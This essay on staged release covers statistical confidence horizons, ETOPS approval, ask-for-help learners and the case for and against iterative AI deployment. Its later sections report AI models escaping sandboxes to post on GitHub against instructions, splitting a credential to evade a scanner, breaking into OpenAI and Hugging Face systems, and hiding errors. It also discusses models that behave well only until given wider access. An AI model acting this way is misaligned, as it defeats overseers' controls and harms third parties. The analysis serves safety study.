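With a prior of 0.92, a clean record covers operation until the accumulated total reaches six times its present level. For a fixed fleet, two clean months therefore cover the next ten. A growing fleet reaches that limit sooner. If vehicles join at a steady rate, accumulated operation grows with the square of time, so it reaches six times its present level when the elapsed time has grown by a factor of √6, or 2.45. The record therefore covers a further period 1.45 times as long as the time elapsed so far, whatever the production rate, so one clean year covers about the next 17 months.

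Software can spread faster than vehicles. If accumulated use doubles every three months, it grows sixfold in about 7.8 months. The horizon then stays at 7.8 months, no matter how long the product's clean record is.

A jump in production shortens the horizon immediately. After five years of steady production, the horizon is 7.2 years. Doubling production then cuts it to 5.8 years, and quadrupling production cuts it to 4.5. After quadrupling, the horizon takes three more clean years to return to 7.2.

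The move from pilot to production may be the most dangerous increase. Bishop and colleagues describe a hypothetical fleet for a restricted site, with five vehicles in a two-year pilot. At the end of the pilot, the record covers a further 600 vehicle-months of operation, enough for the five vehicles to run for ten years. If ten new vehicles then arrive each month, it lasts only about ten months. Starting with three new vehicles a month and moving to ten after a year keeps this coverage above 15 months throughout. The manufacturer can calculate this in advance and choose a schedule that leaves enough time to react.

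### Where the calculation fails

It is hard to defend a high prior probability that a machine-learning system has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues think such a prior could be plausible for a simple safety monitor, such as one that brakes when a laser sensor detects an obstacle. For a more complex system, the assessor can assume instead that the failure rate is probably below some small bound. But then the conservative estimate of the failure rate can never fall below that bound. If the bound is one failure in 1,000 trials, the estimate will be no lower than that even after a billion clean trials. The developer would have to keep lowering the bound with evidence from elsewhere.

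A single accident reduces the horizon to zero, because it proves that the system has a fault. This rule is sensible in a pilot program, where an accident would be alarming, but it is less useful for a large fleet, where even a very safe type of car will eventually have accidents. Once enough accidents have happened, ordinary accident statistics are a better guide.

Future trials must also resemble past ones for the record to be a good guide. A summer of driving provides little evidence about how a car handles ice, and one test car cannot visit every place where the fleet will operate. A software update can introduce a fault that did not exist when the record was collected. If the developer can show that an update makes nothing worse, the old record still applies, but this is difficult to show for a system that nobody fully understands.

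The calculation also assumes that no attacker is waiting to strike until the system is widely used. Each clean trial is evidence against a fault that causes accidents at random, but not against such an attacker, who would leave the same record as no attacker at all. If an assessor gives a 3% chance to a patient attacker like the one behind the xz backdoor, the chance is still 3% after years of clean, limited use. An AI system that behaved well only until it had wider access would pose the same problem.

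### Old records in new conditions

Developers often have a long record from one setting and a short one from another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) describes a way to use part of the old record instead of accepting or discarding all of it. In its example, a self-driving car has operated in a city in winter and now has to operate there in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous, partly because difficult situations make up 9% of driving in summer and 14% in winter.

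The assessor wants to know whether the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 summer driving scenarios. With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, the conservative confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%. In this example, the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter scenarios would add less and less confidence, because the assessor would still doubt whether the seasons are comparable.

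The example goes from harder conditions to easier ones. A staged release usually goes from easier to harder, starting with trained staff and selected customers and then opening to everyone else. The assessor then has little reason to believe that the new setting is no more dangerous than the old one, and the old record may be worth much less than an eighth of a new one. The paper also leaves changes to the system itself, such as software updates, for later work.

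### What the log leaves out

A record can be long and still lack important details. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car may carry out a planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a false negative). A coarse log records only that the monitor failed, not which of these errors it made.

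Leaving the type of failure out of the log makes no difference while there are no failures, but after one failure it can make the assessor far too optimistic. In one example, the monitor fails after about 900 billion clean decisions. An assessor who accounts for the type of failure needs about ten trillion more clean decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as one who uses the coarse log would estimate. These quantities are far beyond any pilot, and the targets behind them are only illustrative, but an assessor could make the same mistake with a smaller record.

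The gap can even be infinite. Suppose the assessor's evidence doesn't rule out that a good monitor never makes one of the two errors. A single error of that kind may then be such strong evidence of a bad monitor that no later record can restore confidence. Salako and Muhammad's remedy for a coarse log is to repeat the calculation for every possible mix of errors and use the lowest answer.

They also consider an assessor who isn't certain that successive decisions are independent. In that case, the worst-case confidence rises with a clean record at first but eventually falls towards zero. A very long clean run may mean that the car has stayed in easy conditions, which would be little evidence of how it handles difficult ones. A developer who relies on a long record should therefore log the conditions as well as the outcomes.

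### Twin-engine airliners

Airliners go into service long before anyone can show statistically that they meet their safety targets. Rushby and colleagues point out that flight tests might provide 1,000 flights, while a successful type may make 100 million or more. They suggest that regulators in effect need the tests and the evidence from development to cover only the first six months with a few aircraft. Those months then support the next six with a larger fleet. With a prior of 0.92, 1,000 test flights would cover 5,000 more, which ten aircraft each making three flights a day would complete in about five and a half months.

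Regulators openly followed a similar pattern for twin-engine airliners flying far from any airport. If one engine fails, the aircraft has to reach an airport on the other. According to the Federal Register (2003), US rules had long kept such aircraft within an hour's flight of a suitable airport unless the operator had special approval, known as ETOPS (extended range operations with two-engine airplanes). To qualify for flights up to 120 minutes from an airport, an aircraft type normally needed a reliable record of at least 250,000 engine-hours across the world fleet. A year at 120 minutes could then lead to approval for 180.

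Boeing wanted its new 777 to be approved from the day of delivery to fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport. *Special Conditions* (1994), issued by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), made it possible to gain approval without the usual service experience. Norris, writing for FlightGlobal, describes a programme of 1,000 test cycles, 90 of them in a simulated airline operation by United. The FAA then granted the full 180 minutes to the version with Pratt & Whitney engines, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Grants Full ETOPS To Boeing 777, United; JAA Plans 120-Minute Limit*.

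European regulators were more cautious and planned to allow no more than 120 minutes at first. They wanted 50,000 engine-hours of acceptable service before allowing 180 minutes for the version with General Electric engines. Air & Space Magazine's *Moments-Milestones Old Faithful* says that European operators had to fly under the 120-minute limit for a year before they could apply for 180.

On statistical grounds alone, the test programme was too short to replace the service record. Even if every cycle had lasted five hours, the two engines together would have run for only 10,000 hours. One ceiling in later US rules, reproduced by CustomsMobile, is 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. An engine type at exactly that ceiling would have a 61% chance of completing 10,000 hours without a shutdown, but almost no chance of completing 250,000. An engine that was less reliable than it should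 have been could therefore easily have completed the test programme without a shutdown.

The case for early approval had to rest mainly on evidence from before the engine entered service. The FAA's *AC 33 201 1*, later guidance on early approval of engines, requires manufacturers to use what they learned from earlier engines in service to remove known causes of failure from the new design. The new engine must also complete at least 3,000 start-stop cycles in a test that includes simulated diversions. A manufacturer can therefore apply part of an old record to a new product if it knows why the old engines failed.

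Regulators could also limit the danger from each engine failure by limiting how far a plane may fly from a diversion airport. If the second engine fails independently at the ceiling rate, the chance of losing it during a two-hour diversion is about one in 10,000, and a three-hour diversion raises this by half. The rules also require manufacturers to keep reporting shutdowns after approval and to keep the fleet's average rate below the ceiling. The FAA's *Appendix K* still lists the older 250,000-hour route as one of three ways to qualify.

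### Staged access to AI models

Restricting a model to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5, limits the harm if something goes wrong and gives the developer time to learn. But a public launch can bring in so many more users that a clean record among partners is little evidence that the launch will be safe.

Suppose 1,000 people use a model for six months without a serious accident, and the prior of 0.92 is justified. That record covers the next 30,000 user-months. If the developer then admits 100 million people, they will reach that limit in about 13 minutes.

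A gradual release is much better and need not be very slow. If total use may grow sixfold with each clean month, the developer could admit 5,000 people in the second month, 30,000 in the third and 180,000 in the fourth, and could pass 100 million in the eighth. With a prior of 0.50, total use could grow by only 20% a month, so the same expansion would take several years.

This schedule assumes that the developer learns of every accident immediately. If serious harm takes two months to come to light, the last two months of apparently accident-free use are not yet evidence of safety. The earlier record has to cover those two months as well as the month ahead, so total use may grow only sixfold every three months, or about 1.8-fold each month. Reaching 100 million people would take roughly 20 months. Better incident reporting can therefore allow a faster release without additional risk.

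A clean record among selected partners is also weak evidence about deliberate misuse by the public, however long the partners use the model, though it is evidence about accidents in ordinary work. If one member of the public in 10,000 wants to misuse the model, a launch to 100 million people gives access to 10,000 such users, while a group of 1,000 vetted partners may well contain none.

A middle stage with a random sample of the public would fill part of this gap. By the rule of three, the sample needs about 30,000 people for a 95% chance of including at least one who wants to misuse the model. That person may be unskilled, may wait for the full launch, or may succeed unnoticed. Hired attackers and bounties are therefore still needed because they put known attackers into the early stages.

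The prior is also very poor for jailbreaks. Anthropic expected attackers to find ways past Fable 5's safeguards, so a 92% prior of no dangerous weakness would have been far too high. The confidence horizon is useful for rare accidents that a well-built system may never have. For misuse, moving to the next stage should depend more on response latency and on how much damage a jailbreak could do before it is fixed. The developer also needs to be able to reverse one stage without cutting off everyone, which Anthropic could not do when it suspended Fable 5.

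### Learners that ask for help

A learning system can also widen its own freedom gradually by asking a person what to do in unfamiliar situations and acting alone in familiar ones. Trial and error is unsuitable when some mistakes are irreversible. If one of two untried actions leads to lasting success and the other to lasting disaster, a learner cannot test either without risking the disaster.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent with a trusted mentor, such as a human. The agent considers many possible models of the world and keeps just enough of the most probable ones to account for a share β of its belief, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan whose worst result across those models is best. It lets the mentor decide when every plan has a worst-case value of zero, or when a random draw from its beliefs suggests that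 the mentor would do much better.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. For any such event, one of the agent's models matches the real world except that the event ends all reward forever. Nothing the agent observes before the event can rule this model out. If β is high enough to keep the model under consideration, the agent avoids the event or asks the mentor, even if its designers never thought of the event.

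The probability of breaking this rule is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the agent's initial belief in the true model of the world and c is the weight of the imagined world relative to the true one. Suppose c is 0.1 and w is 0.001. Keeping the probability below 5% then requires β to be at least 99.9995%. If the mentor makes all the decisions at first, the agent's belief in the true model can rise before it acts alone. With w at 0.9, a β of 99.55% is enough. A supervised early period therefore makes the same guarantee possible with less pessimism.

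The theorems require the possibilities the agent considers to include both the true world and the mentor's way of acting. The event must be simple enough for the agent's models to represent, and the mentor must not cause it. Cohen and Hutter could not make the calculation practical for a powerful agent. They also give no limit on how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level, so their results don't establish how long the early window lasts.

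Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that can avoid these calculations by judging how similar situations are. They first prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks its mentor about a shrinking share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. In the example behind the proof, the possible situations fall into many small groups, and advice about one group reveals nothing about the others, so the learner has to guess in every group it has not asked about.

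The result becomes positive under two conditions. The mentor's behaviour must belong to a known class simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. An action the mentor takes in one situation must also be almost as safe in a similar one, an assumption called *local generalization*. The learner then mostly follows a standard algorithm, but asks the mentor when it is about to take an action that the mentor hasn't shown it in a similar enough situation. As the run gets longer, both the share of decisions it asks about and its total extra risk compared with the mentor go to zero.

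Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the number of questions in T decisions is T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. For a million decisions, the bound is about 100,000 questions with one feature, or one decision in ten, and about 720,000 with ten features. Questions about unfamiliar situations become rarer as the record of advice grows. But the learner also asks at random, at a steady rate that depends on the planned length of the run, so the mentor can't leave after the early period.

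The 2024 learner only had to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to a learner that must also do its task well, in a world where its actions have lasting effects and nobody can reset it. Under similar conditions, the learner's average shortfall compared with the mentor and how often it asks for help both go to zero. An earlier approach assumed a limited number of situations, so that the learner could eventually ask about all of them. The new theorem also covers worlds where no situation recurs exactly.

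All these results depend on the mentor, because a learner that matches a careless mentor will be careless too. The learner must also recognize what is unfamiliar, and Plaut acknowledges in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that the algorithm needs perfect measurements of similarity, which real systems don't have.

Experiments suggest this is a serious obstacle. In CoinRun, a simple video game, researchers trained an agent on levels where a coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. Plaut and others then tested ways for the agent to decide when to ask for help. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. Asking when the agent had no strongly preferred action worked moderately better.

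If no mentor is available, the learner can decline to act. Plaut tested this with 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks involving software tools. Instructions to quit when the consequences were unclear raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Plaut notes that part of the improvement may have come from mentioning safety at all rather than from the option to quit.

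A 2026 theorem by Liaw and Plaut covers a learner that can act or fall back on a safe default. The learner explores situations close to its training and declines those that are too unfamiliar, as a developer might allow familiar uses before strange ones. The guarantee holds only if danger changes gradually as situations become less familiar. That may be true for a robot moving from one warehouse to a slightly different one, but it is much less likely with an attacker, who can make a dangerous request look ordinary, as in the Fable 5 bypass.

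## Whether it is right to learn from release

A staged release reduces the number of people who face a system before its safeguards have much of a track record, but some people still have to face it that early. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has given the best-known argument for accepting this. Its policy of *iterative deployment* is to release a series of gradually more capable systems and use what it learns from each to make the next safer.

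OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of AI progress. If powerful AI arrives in a sudden jump, developers can only practise by treating weak systems with more caution than those systems seem to need. OpenAI took this view when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. If progress is continuous, working with each system helps developers prepare for the next, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI now holds the second view, and adds that gradual release gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit from AI.

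The argument depends on four premises, though OpenAI does not set them out in this form:

1. Some dangers appear only in use.
2. Early errors are small and reversible.
3. Somebody notices the failures.
4. Fixes arrive before serious harm.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the document tilts the company towards release unless someone has conclusive evidence of an immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). The burden of proof matters most for a new system, because neither side has much evidence yet, so whoever has to prove the case will usually lose. But OpenAI has also made commitments that put the burden on itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. The document Brundage criticized also accepts that some models may become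 too risky to release normally. OpenAI might then limit them to trusted users, or release only tools the AI has developed.

### Dangers that appear only in use

OpenAI's best evidence for the first premise comes from its internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which it describes in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Earlier models gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they work, but this one often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI told it to post its results only on the workplace messaging service Slack, but the rules of the public contest it was working on called for submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox and submitted its results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model for using an access credential. The model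 split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program ran.

OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this kind of behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor.

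This is good evidence for learning from use, but weaker evidence for learning from public release. Both the use and the evaluation in which the model escaped its sandbox were internal, so longer and more realistic tests might have been enough to reveal the problem.

The think tank Centre for Future Generations also believes that tests before release miss a lot, but it argues that governments should therefore decide which systems are too dangerous to build at all. Its *Why we should regulate AI before development* points out that Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users after its launch, and that people got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day.

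A model can also be dangerous before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) warns that thieves may steal the model, staff may misuse it, and the model may pursue aims its developer did not intend. METR supports testing before release but considers it insufficient because the danger starts earlier.

Events in 2026 supported METR and showed that the early window can open well before launch. In July, during an internal security test, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article. They broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Discloses Six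 New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, reports six more cases in which unreleased models did things such as hiding errors or misusing credentials.

### Errors that are not small or reversible

Whether a limited release is worthwhile depends heavily on how large early errors can be. Suppose that launching a system to everyone today would cause 100 units of harm, and that more testing would reduce this to 60. Adding a limited release would reduce it to 40, but the limited release would itself cause 5 units, so the total would be 15 units lower than with testing alone. If the limited release could also cause a disaster with a million units of harm, it would be worthwhile only if the probability of that disaster were below 15 in a million, or about one in 67,000. By the rule of three, establishing this from experience would take 200,000 similar releases without a disaster.

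The calculation assumes that only the limited release risks the disaster. If the developer would otherwise launch to everyone and run the same risk, the limited release may still be safer. Much of the disagreement is about what the alternative to a limited release would be. Supporters of iterative deployment tend to compare it with a bigger launch later, while some critics compare it with not building the system.

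In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue that developers cannot wait to see the worst harms happen before deciding how to prevent them. Work on safeguards therefore has to begin before there is clear evidence of the capabilities that make them necessary, a problem they call the "evidence dilemma". They propose testing each model for dangerous capabilities, forecasting when a model will cross a threshold, and having the safeguards ready by then.

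Even small errors can be hard to reverse. OpenAI quickly withdrew the contest entry that its model had posted on GitHub, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The method was harmless, but withdrawing a dangerous one would not have kept it from spreading either.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, later fixes don't reach the copies other people hold. CFG notes that removing a model's safety mechanisms can cost as little as $200. Learning from release therefore offers much less protection for open-weight models than for models that stay on the developer's computers.

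### Problems that must be solved at the first attempt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) argue that developers could not learn from the most important error, because nobody would be left to try again. Developers can study and repair AI systems that are too weak to overpower humanity, but the same methods then have to work on the first system that is strong enough, in untested conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach afterwards for repairs. Their argument is compatible with developers learning from release, as long as the lessons don't cover that first system.

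The usual reply is that progress is continuous. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, a flaw in the method should show up while the damage is still limited. Shah and colleagues rely on this assumption. They concede that a jump from the chatbots of 2025 to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete would very likely bring a major unforeseen problem. But they don't expect such jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase gradually.

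The incidents of 2026 partly support both sides. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" and tightened its controls, which is how learning from continuous progress should work. But a gradual increase in ability can still cause a sudden increase in danger. A model only slightly more persistent than its predecessor may be the first to escape its sandbox. A system that recognized its own weakness might also behave well until it was strong enough to stop, giving developers no warning.

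Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems. But *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for a company racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It is reasonable to hold both views, because even if iterative deployment works well for a coding assistant, it may not work for a system that could take control.

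### Whether anyone notices

Developers can't learn from failures that nobody notices. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes a computer simulation of evolution in which a researcher wanted to prevent organisms from reproducing faster. He tested each mutant in isolation and removed those that reproduced faster. The organisms evolved to recognize the test environment and stop reproducing while they were in it. The test gave false reassurance even though the organisms had no intention to deceive anybody.

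Learning during use could also make safety evaluations out of date. Today's leading models are frozen before release, so the model that evaluators test is the one that people use until the next update. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, describes an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept or correct its suggestions. Some users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have a legitimate purpose. The assistant gradually learns that giving in after an objection pleases people, so it refuses less often than it did when it was evaluated, although nobody has attacked it.

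Such a change could be too slow to notice, as with a slowly poisoned anomaly detector. Constant testing might not solve the problem, because the assistant could learn from the tests and get better at passing them. Oxford AIGI suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state, re-evaluating it automatically if it drifts further, and logging what it has learned. None of these measures is fully developed. Frontier models do not yet learn continuously at scale, so this concern applies mainly to future systems.

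Monitoring of frozen models has become faster. In July 2026, OpenAI began its security response to the Hugging Face break-in only the day after the models had disrupted an internal service they were misusing. On September 20, a model in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

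### Whether fixes arrive in time

OpenAI then took two and a half hours to stop the September run. It has since built a central control system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to 日本時事新聞. The system works even if researchers did not include a stop function in their own programs, and if it fails, the models' output also stops. But the 35 seconds start with the order, and people can still take hours to decide whether to give it.

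Developers can also stop a model much faster than they can repair the weakness. After the September incident, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking. As in the misuse safety case, developers need to respond faster than the harm develops.

Faster progress makes it harder to learn from release. Suppose fixing a type of failure takes 60 days. If capability, by some measure, doubles every six months, models will be about 26% more capable by the time the fix is ready. If it doubles every month, they will be four times as capable, and the fix may be out of date. Shah and colleagues consider such acceleration plausible once AI automates much of AI research. Their assumption of continuity offers little protection, because it concerns how capability responds to computing power and effort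 and does not limit how much capability may change in a month.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for the industry to slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. This amounts to admitting that the fourth premise may be false at the present speed.

### The costs of withholding

Waiting also has drawbacks. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure many other diseases. A developer that waits may leave the market to a less careful competitor. Security specialists lose a tool for finding flaws, as they did during the suspension of Claude Fable 5. Laboratory tests will never reproduce everything that millions of users do.

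These are good reasons against withholding a useful system indefinitely, but they are weaker against a short delay. If a model's benefits are the same every month, a six-week delay loses six weeks of them, while irreversible harm has no such limit. Anthropic has postponed the first main phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling this "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Much of the downside is that Anthropic loses position to competitors, which matters more to the company than to the public unless the competitors are more reckless.

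Society can also start adapting before a release. METR gives the example of image generators that can produce convincing fakes of any scene. People who know such systems exist can be suitably distrustful instead of falling for the fakes. A developer can warn people by describing what an unreleased model can do.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue more broadly for preparing society. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience would directly support the second premise. If hospitals can keep working through a cyberattack, for example, an error that helps an attacker does less damage, whether or not the developer notices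 it. Resilience would also help against models from developers who ignore every safety rule.

But resilience takes time to build. Shah and colleagues recommend building it partly by using AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly, yet Lbath and colleagues found that software repairs have not become noticeably faster in recent years. Society also cannot become resilient to a disaster that leaves no chance of recovery, so this case for resilience does not answer Yudkowsky and Soares.

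### Who bears the early risk

Some early users knowingly accept risk, as do people who install Debian's unstable edition. But Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's security test, and the victim of a cyberattack may never have used the model that helped the attacker. Terms of service cannot secure consent from everyone at risk, because those people are often not customers. METR objects that developers who build powerful models in secret endanger the public without its "knowledge or consent". It argues that people deserve to know what protective measures exist and to have independent experts examine them.

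Nobody can ask every bystander for permission, so the nearest substitute is probably a decision by accountable public institutions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself and argues against entrusting Amodei with so much power. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A proposal can be sound even if its author benefits, but the author's interest is a good reason for someone else to set the rules and check compliance.

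Liability would at least make developers pay for some of the harm. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, Amodei says that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. But when a system is new, a careful developer may cause harm that nobody could have foreseen, and under this fault-based rule the victim would bear the loss. A compensation fund that developers pay into would cover such cases better, although no fund could compensate for a catastrophe.

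### Checks before release in 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. During staff use, the model can access the internet, internal messages and source code, so OpenAI first tests how it behaves and how easy it is to monitor. If the evidence of safety is insufficient, the company may stop training or withhold release.

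OpenAI's rules increasingly apply before release, as METR recommended. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, even one OpenAI never plans to deploy. *Path to Astra* names the first model to reach that level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, saying developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal it has not yet reached.

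Outside checks have grown as well. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that Apollo Research, METR and two other organizations will assess the company's models and monitoring from the inside. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York law already requires frontier developers to test their models and publish both a summary of the results and a safety framework. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

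*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes stronger legislation that would require testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders. It would also block the training or deployment of models whose capabilities pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei also wants a waiting period, of 60 to 90 days according to Parekh (2026, *AI*), before a significantly more capable model can help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exception for safety and security work, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve.

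| Measure | Status | Premise it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use and review before public release | In use at OpenAI | Dangers that appear only in use come to light on a small scale |
| Training without internet access | In use at OpenAI | Early errors are small and reversible |
| Pause in general release until classifiers improve | In use at Anthropic | Early errors are small and reversible |
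| Capability thresholds that block training or release | Proposed law | Early errors are small and reversible |
| Outside assessors inside the company | Begun at OpenAI | Somebody notices the failures |
| Duty to report incidents | State law | Somebody notices the failures |
| Halt within 35 seconds of an order | In use at OpenAI | Fixes arrive before serious harm |
| Wait before a model helps build its successor | 14 days at Anthropic, 60 to 90 proposed | Fixes arrive before serious harm |

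The length of the wait makes a large difference. Suppose a new model has a fault that appears at random, on average once in 30 days of use. The chance of seeing it within 14 days is 37%, compared with 86% within 60 days and 95% within 90. A longer wait also leaves more time for a repair. If the fault appears on day 10, a developer with a 14-day wait has four days to fix it before the model starts work on its successor.

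Someone also has to decide which models count as significantly more capable. A developer that improved its models in many small steps might never have to wait, even if the steps added up to a large change. The rule would fail under the gradual progress that iterative deployment assumes, unless regulators compared each model with the last one that completed the wait.
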